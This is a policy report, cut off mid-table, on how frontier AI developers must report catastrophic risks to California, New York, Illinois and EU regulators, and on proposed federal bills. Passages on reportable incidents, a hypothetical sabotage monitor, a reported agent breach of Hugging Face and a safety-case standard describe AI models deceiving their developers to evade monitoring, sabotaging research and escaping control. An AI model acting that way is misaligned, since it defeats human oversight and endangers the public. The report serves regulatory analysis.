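# Mandatory Catastrophic-Risk Reporting by Frontier AI Developers Under Several Agencies

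## What frontier AI developers must report, and to which agencies

Catastrophic-risk reporting laws require the companies that develop the largest artificial intelligence models to tell public authorities how a model could contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage, what they do to prevent such harm, and when something has gone seriously wrong. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the duties in Illinois start a year later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the developers of comparable models since August 2025.

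A catastrophic-risk report is any document that a developer produces under one of these laws. It may be a public account of the developer's testing methods that is dozens of pages long, or a confidential notice of a few lines to an emergency agency, reporting that a model has deceived the developer's engineers.

Governments want these reports because a developer knows things about its models that outsiders cannot observe. Its staff run the tests for dangerous capabilities, see results that are never published, and often use a model inside the company before anyone else has access. To learn the same things itself, an agency would need the model, the computers to run it and people able to design the tests. California's legislators gave a further reason in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They wrote that the major companies already published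 safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same sentence.

The laws impose similar duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists those that recur in the state laws and in parts of the European act: transparency reports, model documentation, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mostly in which agency receives the documents and what it can do with them.

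### Which risks and which companies

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in the same terms, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

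Legislators then excluded information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up through thousands of small frauds or minor intrusions, however large the total.

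A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models now above the computing threshold at a handful, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm reads all three statutes as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer has its offices. New York's act explicitly applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

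A developer's duties and the penalties it faces both depend on its size. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but it is too small to face the penalty for failing to report one, which in all three states applies only to large frontier developers.

### Six kinds of filing

The frontier AI framework, the longest-lived of the required documents, is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53, in AGORA's text, requires it to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material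 change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute, so each company writes part of the law that binds it and can make that part harder to break by keeping its commitments vague.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must include seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer may put this information in its system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

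Those two documents contain little information about models that the company has not released. The internal-use risk summary is meant to fill that gap. It is a confidential filing, due every three months by default, in which a large frontier developer summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The statutes prescribe no form or length and require a summary of "any assessment", so it is unclear how much a company must file for a quarter in which it assessed little.

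Incident reports are meant to be short. The reporting channel must accept the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

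So far, only Illinois requires audit reports. An outside firm examines whether a large frontier developer has complied with the statute and reports its findings. New York and Illinois both require companies to register by giving their names, addresses, principal owners and contacts for the agency.

These documents are based on the core risk assessment, which is the developer's full internal analysis. None of the three state laws requires a developer to file it. Agencies and the public receive summaries, and the quality of each summary depends on choices by the developer that they cannot see.

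### What makes a report good

A report's quality depends on how complete, accurate, specific, timely and useful for decisions it is. In a hypothetical example, a developer lets a model write and run code on the company's training computers while a second program, the monitor, checks for sabotage. Before the developer files its report, its engineers plant 50 sabotage attempts, and the monitor catches 46.

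Completeness concerns what the report covers. "Four teams run the model unsupervised; we have tested three and not yet the fourth" is a strong statement because the reader learns what remains untested. "We tested our internal uses of the model" is weak because the reader can't tell whether any uses were left out. The statutes encourage completeness by listing topics to cover, though a company can address all ten framework topics with only one sentence on each.

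If a monitor caught 46 of 50 planted sabotage attempts, an accurate developer would report those figures, because writing "Our monitor reliably detects sabotage" would mislead. Accuracy has the firmest legal support of the five. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

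An inspector could check a specific statement such as "An engineer must approve any change the model makes to its own permissions", whereas "We apply robust access controls" is general enough to appear in any company's filing. New York's wording is slightly stricter on this point because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer approaches each topic.

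A report can be untimely because the company files it late or because it describes a model the company no longer uses. Even if both are filed promptly, a report based on tests run last week on the version now in use is more timely than one that relies on last year's tests of an earlier version.

Legislators have done least to ensure that reports are useful for decisions. A strong statement would be, "If the monitor's catch rate falls below 90 percent, we will stop unsupervised runs and tell the agency that day." The agency then knows what to ask next quarter, whereas "We continue to monitor the situation closely" gives it nothing to act on. Illinois requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to compare but no more informative.

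The components can conflict. A developer that reports an incident within three days will get some facts wrong, so all three states let it amend the report later. Completeness can also make a report less useful. In defensive filing, a company reports too much, or in empty general terms, to avoid a penalty for omission, and a reviewer can search the report for a long time without finding the one result that matters.

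### Four regimes

California's statute, enacted on September 29, 2025, is the model for the other two states. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the reporting channel. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risks. Developers post their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites instead, and no agency has a statutory duty to read them. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers. AGORA's text of the statute does not require it to review the internal-use summaries, only to provide a way to submit them and to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

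From January 1, 2027, the California office must also produce a yearly report of anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. Because so few companies are above the threshold, it may be hard to keep them anonymous in an informative report. From the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

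Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law but left some significant differences. Most of these concern the agency. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Unlike California's emergency office, it can make rules and request information beyond what the statute lists, including the frameworks themselves, which developers otherwise only publish. Developers also need the office's agreement to file their internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California they can set any reasonable schedule and notify the state.

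New York also requires large frontier developers to register. The codified provision, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The statement lasts two years, or less if ownership of the model or other material facts change. Developers pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares.

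The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. The statute itself does not require companies to submit their frameworks, so DIGIT will have to require submission by rule or work from the published versions. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

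Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The legislature had passed it by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law's main novelty is that developers must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which no other state requires.

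The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and payment for the audit may not depend on its result. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the developer can insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the method, and a lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either of them asks to see the auditor's report, the developer may still redact it. The audit tests only compliance with the statute, which includes compliance with the developer's own framework, so an auditor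 could give a clean report to a company whose framework sets its thresholds too high.

The Illinois duties start in stages. Registration begins on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin on January 1, 2028. The provisions on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incidents set no later date, so the act's general start date in January 2027 appears to apply to them. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report would therefore summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though the developer should already have one for California.

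Lawyers describe the three statutes differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, with shared definitions and thresholds, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because a developer can apply one definition of catastrophic risk in all three states but must still keep track of different recipients, schedules and registration periods.

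The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the state laws and includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. They must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

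The act leaves the practical detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, similar in purpose to the American frontier AI framework, and a Model Report on each covered model. The report contains the results of the risk assessment and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of compliance.

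In the American states, developers publish their framework and their assessment of a released model, and do not have to send either document to an agency. In Europe, they send fuller versions to the regulator and publish a summary only where the code calls for one.

| Regime | Companies covered | Main documents | How often | Who receives them | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
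| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Framework; transparency report; internal-use risk summary; incident report | Framework: yearly review. Transparency report: each release. Summary: every 3 months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule. Incident: within 15 days | Public website for the framework and transparency report; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
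| New York, RAISE Act | As California | As California, plus registration | As California, except: other summary schedules need the office's agreement; incident within 72 hours; registration every 2 years | Public website; DIGIT for summaries, incidents and registration | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration and cost assessments | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
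| Illinois, SB 315 | As California | As New York, plus an independent audit report | As New York, except: registration and audit every year | Public website; emergency management agency; Attorney General also receives incident and audit reports | Attorney General; emergency management agency for registration and fees | As New York |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notification; Safety and Security Framework and Model Report (under the code); serious incident report | Notification: within 2 weeks. Framework: yearly review. Model Report: at market release, then updates. Incident: without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

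All three states set a shorter deadline for imminent danger to life, requiring the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The maximum penalties differ by orders of magnitude. California's maximum per violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the states' revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers, while the European maximum rises with company size.

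### Who receives and who enforces

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which responds to threats, hosts the reporting portal, while a prosecutor's office most needs evidence that will stand up in court. The statute allows the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to other state agencies but does not require it to, so the Attorney General may have to enforce a reporting duty without routinely seeing the reports.

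AGORA's text protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This gives the Attorney General a source that the emergency office lacks, so a whistleblower can tell the Attorney General that a filing was misleading before the agency that received it notices.

New York also separates receiving reports from enforcement, but less sharply. DIGIT receives registrations, summaries and incident reports, and after notice and a hearing it can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration. The Attorney General handles all more serious violations, including false statements about catastrophic risk. EconoTimes reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for this work, the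 AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on November 17, 2026, and that hiring was still under way. The act directs DIGIT to consider sending reports to her office, as appropriate.

The Illinois General Assembly instead required developers to send each incident report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and both must review it. The Attorney General can sue developers. Quarterly internal-use summaries still go only to the agency, which cannot sue over them. The Illinois system is new, so it is too early to know whether the Attorney General's review makes incident reports more careful or more guarded.

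In the European Union, the Commission both receives developers' documents, through its AI Office, and enforces the rules. It can demand more information, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and, since August 2026, impose fines. The Commission can act without waiting for another agency to pass on information, but a developer that volunteers unfavorable information is giving it to the authority that may later penalize it.

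### Parallel filing, joint review and lead agencies

When several reviewing agencies are concerned with the same risk, a legislature can organize their work in several ways. Under parallel filing, a developer reports separately to each agency, and each draws its own conclusions. In a joint review, two or more agencies assess one document and must reach, or try to reach, a common decision. Under a lead-agency arrangement, one agency receives and assesses the filing, and the others rely on its work.

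The present laws use parallel filing, so a developer reports separately in each jurisdiction. If a large frontier developer active in all four jurisdictions discovered an event in February 2027 that was reportable in each, it would owe reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, DIGIT, the Illinois emergency management agency, the Illinois Attorney General and the AI Office in Brussels. Three state bodies would also expect its internal-use summaries, for a total of twelve submissions a year at the default interval. None of the four laws requires these bodies to compare what they receive or to agree on what it means.

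Illinois comes closest to requiring joint review. Two agencies must review the same incident report, and the emergency agency must consult the Attorney General when it sets up the reporting channel and when it writes its annual report. But the act does not require the two to agree on a finding about any particular incident, so one could consider a report adequate while the other prepares to sue over it.

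DIGIT and the California emergency office look more like lead agencies, since each is the single point of entry for confidential filings in its state and may pass incident reports on, but no other agency has to accept their assessment. The AI Office is closer to being a lead agency because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A developer therefore does not have to satisfy 27 national regulators separately about its model's risks, although some incident reports also go to national authorities.

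The state laws could accommodate a lead agency. Each lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that declares its intent to meet the federal standard, and does so, is then treated as complying with the state duty. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois, federal compliance can substitute for compliance with the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Developers would no longer have to send California a separate copy of the incident report, but they would still have to send one to DIGIT in New York at the same time as they report to the federal authorities.

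## Proposed reporting regimes and how they would divide the review

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report catastrophic risks, so the state clauses that accept an equivalent federal standard do not yet have a federal statute to apply to. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model to report to it quarterly on their training runs, security and safety tests. The proposal depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule, and no developer ever had to file under it.

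The most detailed proposal since then is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three sponsors from each party and no action beyond referral to two House committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a floor vote could follow in December. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill. By the end of the month she had published a summary of her changes but no new text. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

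### Reports to a new Under Secretary

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive the reports. It uses the states' computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, with cyber weapons added. It classifies companies by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in development costs would therefore be large under the bill, but not in any of the three states.

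Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The report would contain much the same facts as under the state laws, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. As in the states, if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to alert a law enforcement agency.

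Large frontier developers would send a summary of their internal-use risks at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. The Under Secretary would have to review each summary, a duty that California's emergency office does not have. Large developers would also register every year, publish a framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, so a report filed ten days late could cost $10 million. Smaller frontier developers would also face this penalty, whereas the states penalize only large ones.

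The bill's accuracy rules are weaker than those in the state laws. It penalizes false information in a developer's registration and material misrepresentations in the report that the largest developers must file after an outside assessment. It bans statements in transparency reports only if the developer knows they are inaccurate or misleading, and it has no express ban on false statements in incident reports or internal-use risk summaries. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency, but state officials cannot prosecute that crime. A state attorney general would have no express ground in the bill for suing over an incident report they believed was false.

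### Who sees the full version

A developer could redact a document before publishing it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security. It would have to explain each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential reports. The bill does not extend this option to California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's DIGIT, which receive such reports under state law.

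| Document | Under Secretary | U.S. Attorney General | State attorney general who has opted in | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework; transparency report | Full copy | Published copy | Published copy | Published copy, possibly redacted |
| Incident report; internal-use risk summary | As filed | No automatic copy | As filed | Yearly anonymized totals for incidents only |
| Annual compliance audit | Redacted copy under one clause, full copy under another | Redacted copy | Redacted copy | Summary and redacted copy |
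| Verifier's assessment report | Full copy | Redacted copy; full copy on request | Redacted copy; right to the full copy unclear | Summary and redacted copy |
| Verifier's supplemental report | Full copy | No automatic copy | Copy | Nothing |
| Developer's response to an assessment | As filed | No automatic copy | No automatic copy | Nothing |

Some of the table's oddities come from the drafting. The clause on compliance audits gives the Under Secretary a redacted report, but the general clause on redactions requires developers to send the same official the full version of anything they publish. The U.S. Attorney General, who would lead enforcement, would have no automatic access to incident reports, although a state attorney general who opts in would receive them.

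Opting in also depends on the Under Secretary, who "may" issue regulations on how to do it but has no deadline. An Under Secretary who did not want to share reports with the states could choose not to issue them.

### What licensed verifiers would file

Very large frontier developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess how developers manage risk. An IVO would assess whether a company's framework, and the company's conduct under it, are good enough, while the annual compliance auditor checks whether the company followed the framework.

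The standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. The bill prescribes no method for this. Each applicant for an IVO license proposes its own measures, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate, so two licensed IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

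If an IVO finished an assessment on March 1, it would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal opportunity to soften it first. By March 15 the developer would tell the IVO how it intended to correct any weaknesses. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were sufficient. By March 31 the developer would send the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. The IVO would have to produce a new assessment at least every six months.

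An IVO that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to file a supplemental report, rather than waiting six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The department that receives a developer's internal-use summaries could therefore also stop the model they describe, which no state agency can do.

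The licensing rules give IVOs a reason to report too much. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless the IVO identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. The safest course for an IVO is therefore to record every doubt, which would make it harder for the Under Secretary to tell which ones matter.

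### The order of lawsuits

Both the U.S. Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in could sue a developer, but the federal case takes priority. Suppose California's attorney general wants to sue over a late incident report and a false claim in a transparency report. The office must first send its complaint to the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary, unless advance notice is not feasible. The U.S. Attorney General may intervene in the case.

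In April the Justice Department sues over the late report only. This pauses California's claim about the late report until the federal case ends, but its claim about the transparency report continues. If the Justice Department had sued first, California could not have brought the late-report claim while the federal case was pending. The paused claim resumes if a court dismisses the federal suit without a binding decision on the merits, but the bill does not specify what California may still seek after a federal judgment or settlement.

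This spares a developer from defending against the same claim twice. It could also let a slow or half-hearted federal suit delay a stronger state suit, because the bill sets no deadline or standard for the Justice Department's handling of its case.

### Earlier and rival proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that they had not yet formally introduced the draft. They later split it into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, and the safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act.

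The draft also provided for IVOs and let states opt in, on somewhat broader terms. State attorneys general could choose to receive all the non-public information provided under its transparency, auditing and verification provisions. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described the result as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", intended to keep reporting working even if the federal government neglected it.

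The two versions also differ in how much state law they would preempt, or override. The draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, including a California law on publishing summaries of training data, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption, as Capitol Releases reported. They also removed the time limit.

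Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a simpler system in the AI Incident Reporting Act. He introduced the bill on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, and Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that Commerce would select the covered models by their capabilities. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as events, including evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act does not treat such a discovery as a critical safety incident, so under that bill Commerce might first learn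 of it from the next quarterly summary.

Moran also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Under an earlier proposal described by Sen. Blackburn's office, reports would also go to Homeland Security, and developers' employees could report anonymously. If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, a developer could have to report the same event separately to two federal departments, with different deadlines.

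The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, so the bill might not have required a report on it. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident and makes no exception for tests.

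California recommendations from November 2026 would strengthen the state's own reviewers. They call for incident reports within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, unredacted findings from verifiers, and emergency orders to shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent the state from adopting the first two. It might allow the shutdown orders, because it overrides state rules only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its clause making Commerce's emergency orders exclusive binds only federal officials. A developer could still argue in court that a state order conflicted with the federal system.

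### Following one report through an equivalence clause

The state clauses that let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's requirements would reduce duplication without overriding state law. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would designate the federal law by regulation, and that law would not have to require reports to California. If a developer declared that it would follow the federal standard and then failed to meet it, the developer would violate California law.

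Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act without its preemption clause, California has designated it, and a developer has made the declaration. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer's engineers confirm that a model used inside the company has deceived them to get around its monitor, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer reports this to the Under Secretary on Wednesday, within the 72-hour deadline, which also satisfies its obligation in California.

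California's attorney general receives a copy of the report after opting in, but the bill provides no way for the report to reach the state's emergency office. That office might therefore leave the incident out of its annual public account.

By choosing the federal standard, the developer had given up California's ordinary 15-day deadline. If it had waited until the following Monday, it would have broken California law, even though that deadline was more than a week away.

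California's declaration would have no effect in New York, which would have to designate the federal law separately. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit should help the Act qualify under the broader Illinois clause, but Illinois would still have to decide whether the federal standards were equivalent. Until all three states had acted, the developer would owe at least one state report as well as the federal one.

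### Whether states should keep their own reviewers

Section 9 of the bill would make most of these steps unnecessary. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill's wording is less clear, because "new" could mean only obligations that states create after the federal law passes. The ban on enforcement suggests that the sponsors meant existing laws too, but a court would probably have to settle the question.

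The preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties would start later. Commerce would have 180 days to open its incident channel, and developers would have at least a year before their frameworks and audits were due. The first IVO assessments would start up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed an IVO able to do them. A developer that lost control of a model in the second month might not have to report it to any state or federal agency unless the danger to life was imminent.

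Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that the market for verification would take years to set up, while the states would lose their powers immediately. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Congress could meet this objection by delaying preemption, and the sponsors would still get a national standard.

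The disagreement about the national standard is harder to resolve. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December 2026 that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) gives his examples as age verification and differing definitions of AI products. Few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations, and the three state frontier laws already share their main definitions, so his cost argument is weaker for catastrophic-risk reports than for AI law in general.

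His association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is of little use for judging the cost of sending an incident report to three more offices.

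A better argument for a federal recipient is that catastrophic risks cross state lines, and a federal department can compare a report with intelligence that states do not have. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should handle such risks. These are good reasons to send every report to a federal department, but not to bar states from requiring copies.

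Those who want to keep state reviewers worry about relying on a single administration. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's own frontier AI bill, which would have sent incident reports to a state office, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An administration with that attitude could leave the Under Secretary's office short of staff or leave reports unread. The sponsors answer that state attorneys general could read the reports and sue. But they could do so only if the Under Secretary had written the rules for opting in, and a federal suit could still block theirs.

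States can also respond to new risks while Congress is deadlocked. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter in June opposing the earlier draft's three-year freeze, and their objection applies more strongly to a bill with no time limit. The bill allows some changes without new legislation, since the Under Secretary must review the rules for frameworks every year and can add to the contents of incident reports. But the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold, not lower it, and Section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model of any size. If a model trained with computing power below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, the bill would not require its developer to file a federal report, and states could not require one either.

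Even people who favour federal oversight disagree about how much state law it should preempt. Carson complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft turned the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because of its preemption.

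Trahan moved closer to the critics' position on November 19 with a revised summary that proposes a federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, and that the new version would expand incident reporting. Lieu has also said he would reject a federal ceiling.

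A federal floor would preserve state reviewers, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this problem. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but its ban on false statements is broader. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, a developer would follow the federal deadline and California's ban. If they compared each law as a whole, California could lose its broader ban because of its slower deadline. Trahan has not yet published the wording that would determine which comparison applies.

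## Writing one risk assessment that serves several regulators

Unless Congress replaces the state laws, a large frontier developer will have to describe the same internal risks to several agencies. The laws mostly let the company choose the form of that description. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York's wording calls for slightly more detail, so a text that satisfies New York should also satisfy California.

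A developer can therefore write one core risk assessment and draw every filing from it. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed what such an assessment should contain.

### The harmonized standard

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper offers a single standard, well above the legal minimum, for reports to California, New York and the European Union. It focuses on internal use, which can begin weeks before a model is announced. For example, Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7.

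The recommended report is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that using the model is acceptably safe. It deals separately with two threat vectors. In autonomous misbehavior, the model takes harmful actions on its own initiative. In an insider threat, an employee or contractor misuses, steals or alters the model. Either could sabotage the company's research (for example, by poisoning the next model's training data), directly cause a catastrophe through a bioweapon or large cyberattack, or put a copy of the model weights beyond the company's control. The standard excludes unintentional errors, such as faulty code from a model given a task beyond its ability, and attacks by outside hackers without insider help.

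For each vector, the developer asks whether the model or the insider has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. This gives six questions, each with its own evidence.

| | Autonomous misbehavior | Insider threat |
|---|---|---|
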